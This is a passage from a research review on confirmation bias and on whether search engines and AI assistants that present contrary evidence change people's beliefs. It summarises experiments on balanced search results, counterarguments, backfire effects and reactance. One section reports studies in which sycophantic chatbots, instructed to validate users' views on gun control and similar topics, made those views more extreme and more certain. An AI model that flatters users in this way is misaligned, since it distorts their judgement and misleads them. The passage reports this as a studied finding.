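Simply telling people to try to prove themselves wrong has been less reliable. Gorman and colleagues found that this advice helped people discover the rule in a card game. In the number task, it helped when there were two rules to find, but not in the original version. People may also need a method for testing their own views.

### Political beliefs and a murder case

People care more about their political views than about whether a number rule is "increasing by two". *Weakening the ideological immune system* (2023) tested whether considering the opposite reduces the kind of confirmation bias that drives political conflict. It was a registered report, meaning the journal reviewed the plan before the researchers had results, so a disappointing outcome could not prevent publication. The control group showed biased assimilation and selective exposure, which is choosing to read material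 one expects to agree with. Other groups considered the opposite, learned about bias, or received a message about social norms.

Only the message about norms reduced selective exposure. The researchers found little evidence that considering the opposite did so, and none of the three techniques significantly reduced biased assimilation. This conflicts directly with one of the 1984 experiments, in which considering the opposite reduced biased assimilation. A nonsignificant result does not prove that the technique has no effect, but the newer study deserves more weight on political beliefs because its publication did not depend on the technique working.

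In *What happened and what proves you wrong?*, Lenz, Zohrevand and colleagues (2026) gave 293 current and future German police officers a version of a real murder case that has since been solved, with the suspect's name changed. In 2000, an attacker killed one child and injured another in a park in the Dutch town of Schiedam. A court convicted a man known as Kees B., who had confessed, although records showed he could not have reached the park in time. Years later the real killer confessed, and DNA evidence confirmed his guilt.

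The officers first wrote down their view of the case. They then learned that the man could not have arrived before 17:27, and that the crime had ended by 17:34. Half of them listed ways this evidence supported their first view, and the other half listed ways it contradicted that view. Finally, they rated the man's guilt from 0 to 100. The average was about 43 for those who had looked for support and 44 for those who had looked for contradictions. The data were nearly seven times as likely if the instruction to look for contradictions had no effect as if it had one. Officers who began by reconstructing events did no better than those who began by naming a suspect.

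However, many of the officers probably didn't hold the mistaken belief that the exercise was meant to correct. Of the 159 who clearly named a likely suspect at the start, more named the surviving child, a 12-year-old boy, than the man. An officer who argued against their own suspicion of the boy had no reason to think the man less guilty, and might even have thought him more guilty.

The officers also proposed three next steps for the investigation. Those who had looked for contradictions suggested more steps that could prove an assumption wrong, such as asking the man's colleagues whether he had left straight after clocking out. The evidence for this effect is weak, because the two people who classified the steps agreed on only 56% of those they both coded, and the effect disappeared when Lenz and colleagues counted only the 237 officers who had followed their instructions. The result is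 still encouraging, since an investigation depends on what people look for as well as what they conclude.

Earlier experiments on criminal cases also had mixed results. O'Brien found that people were less biased when they tried to refute their own hypothesis, but not when they only thought of other hypotheses. Several other experiments found no effect. After the Schiedam case, the Dutch police began having an investigator from outside the team challenge its reasoning. The benefits of this practice seem subtle, and they depend heavily on how open the team's leaders are to criticism.

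### When more reasons make people surer

Asking people for many reasons against a belief can work less well than asking for a few, as Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) found in *When Debiasing Backfires*. They studied hindsight bias, the tendency to think an event was likely all along once you know it happened. Their students read about a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some students learned nothing about the outcome. The rest read that one side had won, and some of them had to list two or ten ways the other side could have won.

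In the first experiment, with 56 students, those who listed two ways the losing side could have won gave it a 45% chance of winning. Those asked for ten gave it only 24%, although they listed nearly seven on average. In the second experiment, 79 students estimated what chance they would have given the winner if they hadn't known the result. There was also a new group who knew the result but listed nothing.

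| What the students knew and did | Chance they gave the winner |
|---|---|
| Did not know who had won | 48% |
| Knew, and listed nothing | 58% |
| Knew, and had to list two ways the loser could have won | 54% |
| Knew, and had to list ten ways | 68% |

Sanna and colleagues think the students took the difficulty of listing ten ways the Gurkhas could have won as a sign that there weren't many, and that the British had therefore been likely to win. Students found listing ten ways much harder than listing two, and the harder they found the task, the more likely they thought the actual result had been. An earlier study supports this explanation. People who had to recall 12 occasions when they had been assertive rated themselves as less assertive than people who had to recall six. The pattern reversed when they could blame the difficulty on distracting background music.

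Each group had only 17 to 21 students, and they had little at stake in a nineteenth-century war. The experiments are also stronger evidence against asking for many reasons than for asking for a few, because students who listed two did not differ significantly from those who listed none.

The students' inference was understandable. Failing to find objections is evidence for a belief if the person would have found them had the belief been false. An experienced pharmacologist who can't think of a reason why a drug might fail has gained some evidence that it will work. Someone who knows nothing about pharmacology would struggle to think of one whether or not the drug works, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the difficulty should not affect their confidence.

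In a follow-up, *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, people had to think of either four or twelve other ways that a college football game or the 2000 US presidential election could have ended. Thinking of twelve again increased hindsight bias, except among people who attributed the difficulty to their own lack of knowledge, whose judgments tended in the opposite direction. Another follow-up, *Accessibility experiences and the hindsight bias*, found that listing many reasons for the actual outcome made that outcome seem less likely. An assistant might therefore shake a user's confidence more by asking for ten reasons why they are right than by asking for ten reasons why they are wrong, although none of these experiments tested this with a belief that people cared about.

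### Why the results conflict

Part of the conflict comes from giving several different requests the same name. People given the 1984 instruction had to check whether they were applying the same standard to both sides. The police officers had to say how a particular piece of evidence contradicted their view. The students who read about the Gurkha war had to invent alternatives from memory, and the people in the number task had to design tests. There is no particular reason to expect these requests to all succeed or all fail.

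The number task also differs from the others because people found out whether they were wrong. A person who tried 6-4-2 immediately got a truthful answer that was hard to dispute. The police officers never learned what their proposed steps would have turned up, and Lenz and colleagues suggest that better steps might have led to better judgments if the officers had found out. Someone who considers the opposite of a political belief gets no such answer. They can only judge for themselves how good the opposing reasons are, and biased assimilation distorts that judgment.

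The amount of instruction also varied. People given the lesson in opposites saw several worked examples before they began, while the police officers got one short written exercise. Lenz and colleagues think their exercise may have been too brief, and that people may need support at every stage of a decision. (A later section looks at longer training.) The Gurkha experiments are evidence against demanding more reasons from people, but not against giving them more help with a method.

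Sample size explains less. With 60 people in each group, chance is a poor explanation for a gap of about 40 percentage points in the number task. The police experiment was large enough to detect a moderate effect. Given how much its ratings varied, a benefit of more than about five points on the guilt scale is unlikely, but the experiment could have missed a smaller one. The 1984 experiments had 150 people in total, so their estimates are probably imprecise.

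The evidence suggests that people can learn to ask better questions about their own hypotheses, and that this helps when they can get the answers from an outside source. There is much less evidence that arguing against their own view changes people's conclusions about beliefs they care about.

### What an assistant could ask

None of these experiments involved an AI assistant, so applying them to one takes some guesswork, but they suggest that the wording of a question matters a good deal. Asking the supplement user for ten reasons why the supplement might not work is probably the worst choice, because they are likely to run out after two or three and may take this as a sign that it works. Asking for even one reason could have the same effect on people like those in Kuhn's research who could not say what evidence would count against their theories.

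An assistant could reduce this risk by asking for only one or two reasons and mentioning that the question is hard for anyone who hasn't read the trials. This is true, and it gives the user a better explanation for failing to think of any. The assistant could then supply the reasons the user missed. Reading objections takes far less effort than inventing them, so it should feel less difficult, though the assistant would again be choosing the evidence.

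A more promising question might be "What would you expect the trials to show if the supplement did nothing?" This directs attention to the half of the likelihood ratio that people tend to neglect, and it has an answer that the assistant can look up. The user might say that most trials would find no improvement, and then learn that seven out of ten found none. As in the number task, the user would decide what to test and the world would provide the result. The assistant would still have to report all ten trials. (Some researchers have tried something similar with search engines, by prompting people to imagine the opposite query.)

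The question from 1984 could be useful later in the conversation. If the user dismisses the seven unfavourable trials because they were small, the assistant could ask whether the user would have objected to their size if those trials had found an improvement. Given the null result of 2023, there is little reason to expect the question alone to change many minds. But the assistant can also check the size of the three favourable trials. If they were just as small, the user will have to discount all ten or find a better objection.

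## Supplying the evidence through search engines and chatbots

If an assistant finds the contrary evidence, users don't have to think of it themselves. Much of what we know about how people respond comes from research on search engines. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with a total of 9,906 participants, who used Google, ChatGPT and several search tools that the researchers had built.

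The studies concern how people can get one-sided search results without anyone intending it. People often put what they already believe into a search term, and search engines are designed to return the results most relevant to that term. Someone who suspects that caffeine is bad for them may search for "caffeine health risks" and get a page of risks, while a friend searches for "caffeine health benefits" and gets a page of benefits. Both find support for what they already thought. Leung and Urminsky call this the narrow search effect, which is the positive test strategy applied to online search.

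Broader results would solve this problem only if people took them into account. People who saw both sides might still dismiss the evidence against their view, as the students in the capital punishment study did.

### How much the search term matters

Leung and Urminsky asked 768 people for their opinions on topics such as nuclear energy and future crime rates, and for a search term they would use to learn more. Most of the terms were neutral. The share that leaned one way ranged from 9% for crime rates to 34% for the economic effects of the coronavirus. The terms tended to lean towards people's own views, but only weakly (correlations of 0.13 to 0.24). The correlation was stronger (0.34) when another 713 people each picked a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8% of them said they were trying to confirm what they believed, so most of the leaning seems to be unintentional.

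To find out how slanted searches affect people's opinions, the researchers then assigned 1,658 people to search Google for one of two opposite phrases, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". On all six topics, opinions afterwards differed in the direction of the phrase, from 0.29 standard deviations for crime rates to 1.39 for nuclear energy. The phrases alone don't explain this, since opinions of caffeine did not differ among 251 people who saw the same page of results under different search terms. Slanted searches also affected what people did. In an experiment with 346 Dutch undergraduates, 52% of those who had searched for caffeine's benefits chose a caffeinated energy drink to take home, compared with 36% of those who had searched for its risks.

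These experiments exaggerate the everyday problem, because everyone in them had to make a slanted search. In a more realistic one, 751 people rated the health effects of caffeine and then searched Google, either with a term of their own or with "caffeine health benefits and risks". Two people whose initial ratings were one point apart ended up 0.64 points apart on average if both used their own terms, and 0.55 points apart if both used the balanced term. The reduction is statistically significant ($p = 0.029$) but modest. We shouldn't expect the gap to vanish, though, since people may have had good reasons for their original opinions, and one page of search results doesn't cancel those.

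### Imagining the other results or seeing them

People might be able to correct for a slanted search if reminded that it was slanted. To test this, Leung and Urminsky told 431 people to search for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine. Before searching, half considered how their beliefs might have been different if they had used the opposite term. The others considered the same question only after giving their opinions.

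When people got the question too late, those who had searched for benefits rated caffeine at 5.16 on a seven-point scale, and those who had searched for risks rated it at 3.49. When people considered the question first, the ratings were 4.76 and 3.89. The question therefore cut the gap from 1.67 points to 0.87. Leung and Urminsky emphasize that it did not eliminate the gap, but nearly halving it is a good result for a single question. Enke got a similar result when he reminded people about the numbers they couldn't see. In both cases, people knew that something was missing but had to guess what it was.

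In a small study of 130 people, those who searched twice ended up at least as close to their original opinions as those who searched only once.

A search engine can also change which results it returns. Leung and Urminsky built one that looked ordinary, and 333 people used it to look up caffeine with their own search terms. Without telling them, it returned results for their term, for benefits only, for risks only, or for both. People shown both ended up with opinions between those of people shown only benefits and people shown only risks. In a further study, 193 people saw either the results for their own term or a list that alternated between those results and balanced ones. Those who saw the alternating list were more favourable to caffeine than those who saw only the results for their own term (4.72 against 4.22). The alternating list resembles an assistant that answers the question and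 also supplies the other side, but the evidence is weak ($p = 0.036$), and a technical fault cut the data collection short.

In the experiment closest to the subject of this report, Leung and Urminsky asked 793 people to write a question about how age affects mental abilities, and sent each question to ChatGPT with one of two sets of hidden instructions. The narrow instructions were to give the most relevant and accurate answer, in bullet points. The broad ones were to give a balanced viewpoint, with pros and cons, several perspectives and additional details. Both set a limit of about 250 words, so the broad answers had no extra room for the other side. People who read a narrow answer then rated the effect of age on mental abilities at 3.40 on average, while those who read a broad answer rated it more positively, at 3.98. Excluding the 7.1% who said they had been looking for confirmation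 barely changed the difference. An earlier study on the same topic, in which 770 people used a search engine, found a similar difference (3.28 against 3.88).

People found the broad answers about as useful and relevant as the narrow ones. With nearly 400 people in each group, a large drop in either rating would probably have shown up. A company could make the same change by adding a sentence to its chatbot's instructions, and these ratings are some evidence that doing so wouldn't annoy users. However, people may be poor judges of what an answer leaves out. In another of the studies, 674 people looked up a food of their choice, and the search engine secretly showed them only the food's benefits or only its risks. They rated the two kinds of page about equally useful and relevant.

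These studies measured how far people's beliefs moved, not whether they moved closer to the truth. Nobody checked, for example, whether 3.98 is a more accurate view of ageing than 3.40. Only the narrow instructions asked ChatGPT to be accurate. Instructions to give pros and cons could easily make an answer worse if the chatbot gives both sides equal room when the evidence mostly supports one. Leung and Urminsky acknowledge that broader results can expose some people to misinformation they would otherwise have missed, and that they don't help someone who only wants a simple fact, such as when the Eiffel Tower opens.

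The chatbot result is also a difference between two averages, so we can't tell from it whether optimists and pessimists about ageing moved towards each other or everyone became a little more optimistic. The Google experiment with 751 people is better evidence that balanced results weaken the influence of people's original opinions, but the effect was modest.

### Reading counterarguments or writing them

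Leung and Urminsky conclude that changing the system works better than prompting the user, but they did not compare the two in a single experiment. Siebert and Siebert (2023) made a more direct comparison in *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*. They gave 366 people an invented study which found that firefighters who take risks are better at their job, then admitted that it was invented. The false study still influenced the opinions of 251 people after the retraction, and the analysis covers only them.

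One group then read three arguments that firefighters who avoid risks might do better, and tried to think of others. A second group read one such argument as an example and had to write at least three of their own. A third read a short explanation of how discredited information can keep affecting people's opinions, and a control group filled in an unrelated questionnaire. In the table, 4 means attitudes to risk make no difference to a firefighter's success, and higher numbers mean risk-takers do better.

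| What people did after the retraction | Opinion at the start | After the retraction | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read three counterarguments | 3.99 | 5.40 | 3.87 |
| Wrote their own counterarguments | 4.01 | 5.33 | 4.78 |
| Read about the bias | 3.97 | 5.32 | 4.73 |
| Filled in a questionnaire | 4.06 | 5.27 | 5.25 |

Reading counterarguments returned people to roughly where they had started (an effect of 1.36 standard deviations compared with the control group), while writing them got people less than halfway back (0.43). Siebert and Siebert suggest that some people were unwilling to put effort into writing arguments or found it difficult. Based on the Gurkha experiments, people who struggled to write three arguments may also have taken this as a sign that there weren't many.

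This supports the previous section's suggestion that an assistant should supply the objections a user can't think of. But the experiment's conditions favored supplied arguments, because few people have firm opinions about firefighters' attitudes to risk, and Siebert and Siebert measured the effect immediately. They also judged the arguments by whether readers returned to their original opinion, not by whether that opinion was true. Readers ended up slightly past their original opinion, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Everyone had seen the false study, so we don't know whether the same three arguments would have pushed people who had never been misled too far the other way. An assistant that supplies strong arguments against a well-founded belief could push users too far in this way.

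### When an answer mentions the other side

Many chatbot answers already include a caveat. Leung and Urminsky had 774 people each read an answer from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) to a slanted query such as "caffeine health benefits" or "gas prices will go up". The answers acknowledged the opposing view. The one about caffeine's benefits, for example, warned that too much can cause insomnia, nervousness and a fast heartbeat. People's opinions still followed the direction of the query on all four topics. On gas prices, crime rates and nuclear energy, opinions differed by about half a standard deviation between people who read answers to opposite queries.

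This is the best evidence here on the answer-plus-caveat response, and it is discouraging. But nobody read the same answers without the caveats, so the caveats may still have narrowed the gap. The caffeine caveat was also vague, like the warning that failed in the urn experiment. Readers learned from it that caffeine has risks, which most of them presumably knew, but not how those risks compare with the benefits.

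An assistant could also rewrite a slanted question before answering it. Leung and Urminsky noticed that an AI version of Microsoft's Bing search engine changed "nuclear energy is good" to "nuclear energy pros and cons". It did not do this consistently, and in an experiment with 296 people, opinions about caffeine still followed the direction of the search. Bing and ChatGPT have both changed a lot since then, so these results are better evidence of how people read answers than of what current assistants write.

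### Chatbots that agree and chatbots that argue

Leung and Urminsky mostly chose topics on which people change their minds fairly easily, and they expected broader search results to change polarized political views less. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) examined such views in three experiments with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. The chatbot had instructions to validate some participants' views on gun control, and to question others' views and open them up to alternatives. For a third group it had no special instructions, and a control group chatted with it about owning dogs and cats. Everyone rated their support for gun control and their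 certainty before and after. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

The sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and 4.04 points more certain, according to Iyer. The disagreeable chatbots made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than those of the control group, who had talked about pets. The comparison with the control group shows that the disagreeable chatbots had an effect of their own, whereas a gap between the two kinds of chatbot could have come entirely from the sycophantic ones. Rathje and colleagues found that the disagreeable chatbots also reduced certainty.

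A couple of points is a small change, but it came from one short conversation about a subject that many people have had years to make up their minds about. Considering the opposite achieved less in the 2023 experiment on political beliefs, although the two experiments measured different things. But a less extreme view is not necessarily more accurate.

GPT-4o without special instructions did not significantly increase the extremity of users' views, which surprised the researchers. A default that challenges users would therefore replace one that did little measurable harm in this setting. The default chatbot in Batista and Griffiths's number task looks much worse, perhaps because it had to choose the examples and tended to pick ones that didn't expose the user's mistake. An ordinary chatbot discussing gun control may well bring up facts from both sides.

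The third experiment, with 1,183 people, tested whether chatbots influenced people through the facts they gave or the attitude they took. Some chatbots validated or challenged people with facts, and others did so without facts. Chatbots that agreed and supplied facts left people with more extreme attitudes than chatbots that disagreed and supplied facts. When the chatbots gave no facts, whether they agreed or disagreed made no detectable difference. An assistant that expresses doubt about a user's view without giving facts is therefore unlikely to change it much.

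### Do people get more answers right?

Testing whether contrary evidence makes people more accurate requires questions with known answers. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) used such questions in *Confirmation bias: A challenge for scalable oversight*. Scalable oversight is the study of how people can check the work of AI systems that know more than they do. The researchers gave 192 people four two-choice questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants guessed an answer, estimated how likely it was to be right, and then discussed the question with a chatbot running on GPT-3.5 before giving a final answer. They knew that the chatbot was usually but not always right. Its own first answer was right for exactly three of each person's four questions. Before the discussion, half of the participants also read two arguments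 written by a language model, one for each answer.

People guessed correctly 55% of the time before they talked to the chatbot. Afterwards, those who had read both arguments were correct 73% of the time, and those who had not were correct 69% of the time. Statistical tests showed no evidence that the arguments had helped. Someone who always accepted the chatbot's first answer would have been correct 75% of the time.

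Showing the arguments for both sides made people less willing to follow the chatbot. Someone who began undecided and shifted by the average amount would have become about 83% confident in the chatbot's answer without the arguments, and about 74% with them. This could be useful if people became more sceptical mainly when the chatbot was wrong. The planned test found no sign that the arguments made people better at adjusting their trust to whether the chatbot was right, though an exploratory analysis found that people who had read them were right more often when the chatbot was wrong. The arguments also made people's stated probabilities less accurate. The Brier score, which is the average squared error of the forecasts, was 0.376 with the arguments and 0.329 without (lower is better).

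In a later experiment, reported in the published version of the paper, Recchia and colleagues gave people more time and let them do research online. They recruited 106 freelancers for 48 questions spread over several weeks. Everyone saw an AI system's answer before researching each question. One group also received questions from the same system, meant to help them check its argument for accuracy, but did no better than the other group. In both groups, people became more confident in the system's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. The researchers didn't make people look for supporting evidence, but participants may have done so anyway because they had already seen the system's answer, as one would expect from the narrow search effect.

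Recchia and colleagues caution that their results apply only to the simple methods they tested. The topics were also hard for people without specialist training. Someone who can't tell a good argument about contract law from a bad one has little besides the chatbot's reputation to judge by after reading one of each. A representative summary would have told them more, but the researchers did not test one. Batista and Griffiths's random triplets were similar to such a summary, but their participants could check for themselves whether each triplet fitted their guess.

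### From the laboratory to an everyday assistant

Whether these results also hold for assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude depends on several features of everyday use that most of the experiments lacked.

Everyday users often haven't asked for contrary evidence. The experiments reflect this fairly well, since nobody in Leung and Urminsky's last study asked for a broad answer and nobody in Rathje and colleagues' experiments asked for an argument. But participants were learning about or discussing a topic because a researcher was paying them to. None of these experiments tested people who had asked for one side for a purpose, such as preparing for a debate. In a survey by Leung and Urminsky, 84% of 101 people were interested in a "Search Broadly" button, which suggests that many would welcome broader results if they could choose them. The survey didn't measure how often they would press the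 button, or how they would feel about getting the same results without pressing it.

People also use assistants repeatedly, while nearly all these experiments gave them only one answer or one short conversation. The freelancers answered dozens of questions, but the researchers were testing help with fact-checking, not a standing policy of showing contrary evidence. Someone who sees a caveat in every answer might learn to look for the other side, or might stop reading caveats, as people can with warning labels.

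Assistants increasingly personalize their answers using what they remember about a user, whereas the chatbot in Leung and Urminsky's experiment had only the user's question. Researchers at Penn State found that language models mirrored a user's political views more when they could accurately infer those views from the conversation. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) tested nine models on advice, moral judgement and debate. Personalization made the models more emotionally in tune with users, but its effect on the models' independence depended on the role they were playing. These were tests of models, so they don't show how personalization affects people's beliefs. Personalization could also make contrary evidence more useful, because an assistant that remembers which studies a user has read could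 avoid presenting them as new.

An assistant can also be wrong about the contrary evidence. Only Recchia and colleagues told people that the AI system made mistakes and then scored their answers against the truth. Rathje and colleagues measured how extreme and certain people's views were, and a false claim from a disagreeable chatbot could lower both just as well as a true one. Siebert and Siebert avoided the problem by writing the counterarguments themselves.

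Finally, everyday users can leave whenever they like, whereas people in paid experiments usually stay to the end. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) made its conversations a little more realistic by letting participants end them after two and a half minutes and recording how many did. Some of Batista and Griffiths's participants left when they saw random triplets. In Rathje and colleagues' work, people who could choose a chatbot tended to choose one that agreed with them.

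## How people resist contrary evidence

Experiments by Rathje and colleagues suggest that people can accept part of what an assistant tells them and still not want to hear it.

Suppose the supplement user asks for favourable trials and learns that seven out of ten found no effect. They might become more convinced that the supplement works, which psychologists call a backfire effect. They might accept the result but resent the assistant for bringing it up, and buy the pills anyway to show that the choice is theirs. This is reactance, the urge to resist a message because it seems to threaten one's freedom to choose. Or they might use a different assistant next time.

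Each kind of resistance has to be measured differently. Researchers can detect backfire only by comparing the beliefs of people who saw the evidence with those of similar people who didn't, and an unchanged belief doesn't count. Researchers can detect reactance only by asking people whether the message angered or pressured them, because behaviour alone is ambiguous. For example, *Evaluating source credibility effects in health labelling using vending machines* reports that a health label in a hospital increased sales, the opposite of its purpose, though only at one machine and only for credit card purchases. The researchers suggested reactance as one of three explanations, but sales figures can't show how anyone felt. Studies can measure whether people leave only if participants are free to do so.

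### Does contrary evidence backfire?

*When Corrections Fail* (2010), by the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler, made the backfire effect famous. Students read a mock news article implying that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before the US invasion of 2003, and some versions included a correction. Conservatives who read the correction were more likely to believe that Iraq had the weapons than conservatives who didn't, as the journalism institute Poynter (2016) recounts.

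The experiment involved only 130 students, about a quarter of them conservative, according to *5 Things You Should Know About the “Backfire Effect”*, a post on the blog Graph Paper Diaries. If half of the conservatives read the correction, the finding rests on comparing about 16 people with another 16. *Processing political misinformation* reports that when Nyhan and Reifler tried again in 2006, the correction worked on conservatives as intended. It also found no backfire in two experiments of its own. Nyhan and Reifler suggested that the war had become less important to conservatives in the meantime. That is possible, but with groups this small the first result could also have been chance.

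Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018), in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, tested a much longer exposure outside the laboratory. They surveyed 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week, and offered a random subset $11 to follow an automated account for a month. The account reposted 24 messages a day from politicians, media organizations and other prominent accounts on the opposing side, although people didn't know this when they agreed to follow it. Before and after the month, the researchers used ten policy questions to score everyone on a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative. Republicans who got the offer ended up 0.12 points more conservative than those who did not ($p = 0.008$). Democrats who got it were 0.02 points more liberal than those who did not, a difference that could be due to chance.

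Bail and colleagues also give larger estimates, up to 0.60 points for Republicans who could answer every question about the messages. The estimates grow as the definition of compliance gets stricter because the method attributes the whole effect of the offer to the people who complied, so they don't show that people who read more closely reacted more strongly. For example, 121 of the 316 Republicans who got the offer counted as partly compliant, and dividing the offer's effect of 0.12 by 121/316 gives 0.31, the effect the paper reports for that group.

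A month of partisan posts is also very different from a list of trials. Bail and colleagues measured opinions about policy, not factual beliefs, and the messages came from prominent people whom Republicans may have disliked for other reasons. The researchers could not rule out that more political content of any kind would have had the same effect. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* describes a two-month experiment on Facebook in which seeing news from the other side reduced hostility between political camps. The two experiments measured different outcomes, so they don't flatly contradict each other, but together they give little reason to expect backfire in general.

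On factual claims, the best evidence comes from Tom Wood and Ethan Porter, who ran five experiments with more than 10,000 people. They tested corrections of misleading statements by American politicians on 52 topics, deliberately including the polarized ones where backfire seemed most likely. None of the corrections reliably made people more wrong. Mind Hacks' *the backfire effect is elusive* (2018) reports that corrections significantly improved beliefs on 85% of issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives. In an early version of the work, with 36 topics, Wood and Porter found one case of backfire, again about Iraq's weapons, but it disappeared when they used simpler wording.

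Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock reached much the same conclusion in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2018), which reports three large survey experiments on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty. Unlike the 1979 capital punishment study, these experiments randomly assigned the evidence people read, and people on both sides tended to shift their views in the direction that evidence supported.

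Poor measurement may explain some of the reports of backfire. *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment* recounts that Briony Swire-Thompson and colleagues raised this concern in 2020. Most studies that found backfire had asked only one question about each belief, and a single answer is a noisy measure. Suppose a correction lowers everyone's belief by half a point, and each answer, before and after the correction, has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. About 31% of people will appear to have become surer, although nobody has. Averaging four questions with independent errors reduces that share to about 16%. Such errors mostly cancel out in a large group, but they may not in a group of 16 conservatives.

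Another worry is that an assistant has to repeat a false claim to correct it, and that the repetition makes the claim more familiar and therefore more believable. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* tried to replicate an earlier study that had found this backfire effect. The researchers asked several questions about each belief instead of one, and added a version that should have been especially likely to backfire, which listed vaccine myths, labelled as myths, without giving facts to replace them. They failed to reproduce the effect.

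The remaining evidence supports a much narrower claim than the popular one. An assistant that reports seven unfavourable trials is unlikely to make the user surer that the supplement works. The evidence on policy opinions is less settled. Besides the Twitter experiment, there are cases such as one in *Social Sampling and Expressed Attitudes*, in which Republicans became less supportive of climate policies after learning about the health effects of climate change. That paper explains such reversals as changes in the attitudes people choose to express, which can shift without any change in their private beliefs.

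Weak contrary evidence can also be a good reason to hold a belief more strongly, if the user knows it is the strongest the assistant could find. Suppose a user knows that a challenge-first assistant always opens with the strongest contrary trial it can find. There is, say, an 80% chance that a strong one exists if a supplement is useless, but only a 30% chance if it works. Setting aside what the trial found, the assistant is then 3.5 times as likely to open with a weak trial if the supplement works (70% against 20%), so an undecided user, at 50%, should become 78% confident that it works after seeing one. This will happen often if the assistant objects to everything, because many of its objections will be weak. People draw a similar inference when they struggle to list counterarguments, but here the inference is sound.

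### Resenting the message

The psychologist Jack Brehm set out the theory of reactance in 1966. When an order or obvious pressure seems to threaten a freedom that people believe they have, such as choosing what to eat or making up their own minds, they feel an urge to restore it. The urge is stronger when the freedom matters more to them or the threat is greater. They may do what someone told them not to do, come to like the threatened option more, or turn against the person who threatened it, and they can do any of these without disputing the facts.

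Researchers usually measure reactance by asking people how angry a message made them and what critical thoughts they had about it. A 2013 meta-analysis by Stephen Rains supported treating anger and critical thoughts as parts of a single reaction.

Unrequested advice seems likely to provoke resistance. In *Reactance to Recommendations* (2004), Gavan Fitzsimons and Donald Lehmann reported four studies of consumers who received recommendations, from experts or software, that contradicted their first impressions of the options. When the advice was unsolicited, people deliberately chose against it rather than just ignoring it. This is worrying for an assistant that volunteers objections, although a trial result, unlike a recommendation, doesn't tell people what to choose.

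Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026), in *Polite But Boring*, compared three ways for a chatbot to object to a plan. They asked 158 people to imagine scenarios such as being about to order fast food despite having high blood pressure and having decided to eat more healthily. A direct chatbot told them what they should not do and what they should do instead. A polite one asked whether they had considered something healthier. A third seemed to let its disapproval slip out by accident, with some "um"s, then corrected itself. Each person rated the chatbot in two scenarios on scales from 1 to 7 and described in their own words how it had affected their plans.

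| | Direct | Polite | Slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
| Threat to freedom | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Persuasiveness | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |
| Answers saying they would change their plan | 11% | 33% | 22% |
| Answers saying it had no effect | 52% | 27% | 40% |

Average anger was well below the middle of the scale even with the direct chatbot, so most people were not furious. But some reacted as Brehm's theory predicts. One person said the direct chatbot "made me want to watch TV just to spite the algorithm", and added that they knew it was correct, so a survey of factual beliefs would have counted them as successfully corrected.

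Many people found the polite chatbot bland, and one said they would probably just forget about it, so users may not remember a caveat that is polite enough to avoid resentment. Cox and colleagues mention another approach, in which Carpenter and Pascual made a direct request and then reminded people that they were free to refuse. People found this less threatening than either a plain direct request or a polite one, and complied more often. An assistant could similarly report the split of three to seven and add that it can go through only the favourable trials if the user prefers.

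The experiment used imaginary dinners and journeys, and its chatbots gave instructions or suggestions without evidence. Being told to eat vegetables is probably more irritating than learning what a trial found. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how to word an objection than about whether to raise one.

### When objections pile up

Even polite objections might wear people down if every answer contains one. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) studied an assistant that sometimes withheld advice. In their study, 455 people made eight personal finance decisions, such as how to manage debt. Participants chose an option, saw the assistant's advice, and could then change their answer. About half got advice every time. The others were told that the assistant would give advice only when it judged this useful, and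 on two of the middle four questions they saw the message "No advice available." The researchers had actually picked those two questions at random. On the last two questions, everyone got sound advice that differed from their first choice.

The effect depended on how much people thought they knew. Among the 115 who rated their financial skills highest, 38% of answers followed the final advice if the assistant had always given advice, and 53% did if it had sometimes withheld it. Among everyone else, the figures were 73% and 68%, a drop that could easily be chance. On questions the self-rated experts first got wrong, their acceptance of advice fell from 57% to 41% with the assistant that always gave it. Those whose assistant sometimes withheld advice had not become more receptive than they were at the start, with acceptance at 61% before it first withheld advice and 67% afterwards.

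Wolczynski and colleagues found no sign of reactance, which had seemed a likely explanation because the assistant that always gave advice also disagreed with people more often. Among the self-rated experts who always got advice, those who had faced more disagreement were no less likely to accept the final advice. If anything, acceptance fell further among those who had faced less. But this analysis included only around 50 people, so it could have missed a modest effect.

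Wolczynski and colleagues favour another explanation, that repeatedly weighing advice against one's own judgement is tiring. The self-rated experts did report less mental effort with the quieter assistant (2.1 against 2.6 on a five-point scale). But the researchers estimate that this accounts for only about 2 of the 15 percentage points, which leaves most of the difference unexplained.

The result is still a reason to show contrary evidence only when it matters, at least to users who consider themselves knowledgeable. But an assistant that leaves out weak objections has to make that policy clear. Participants in this experiment knew that the assistant sometimes held back, and they could see when it did. A user who gets an answer without a caveat can't tell whether the assistant found no contrary evidence, found some but left it out as unimportant, or never looked.

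### Suspecting the messenger

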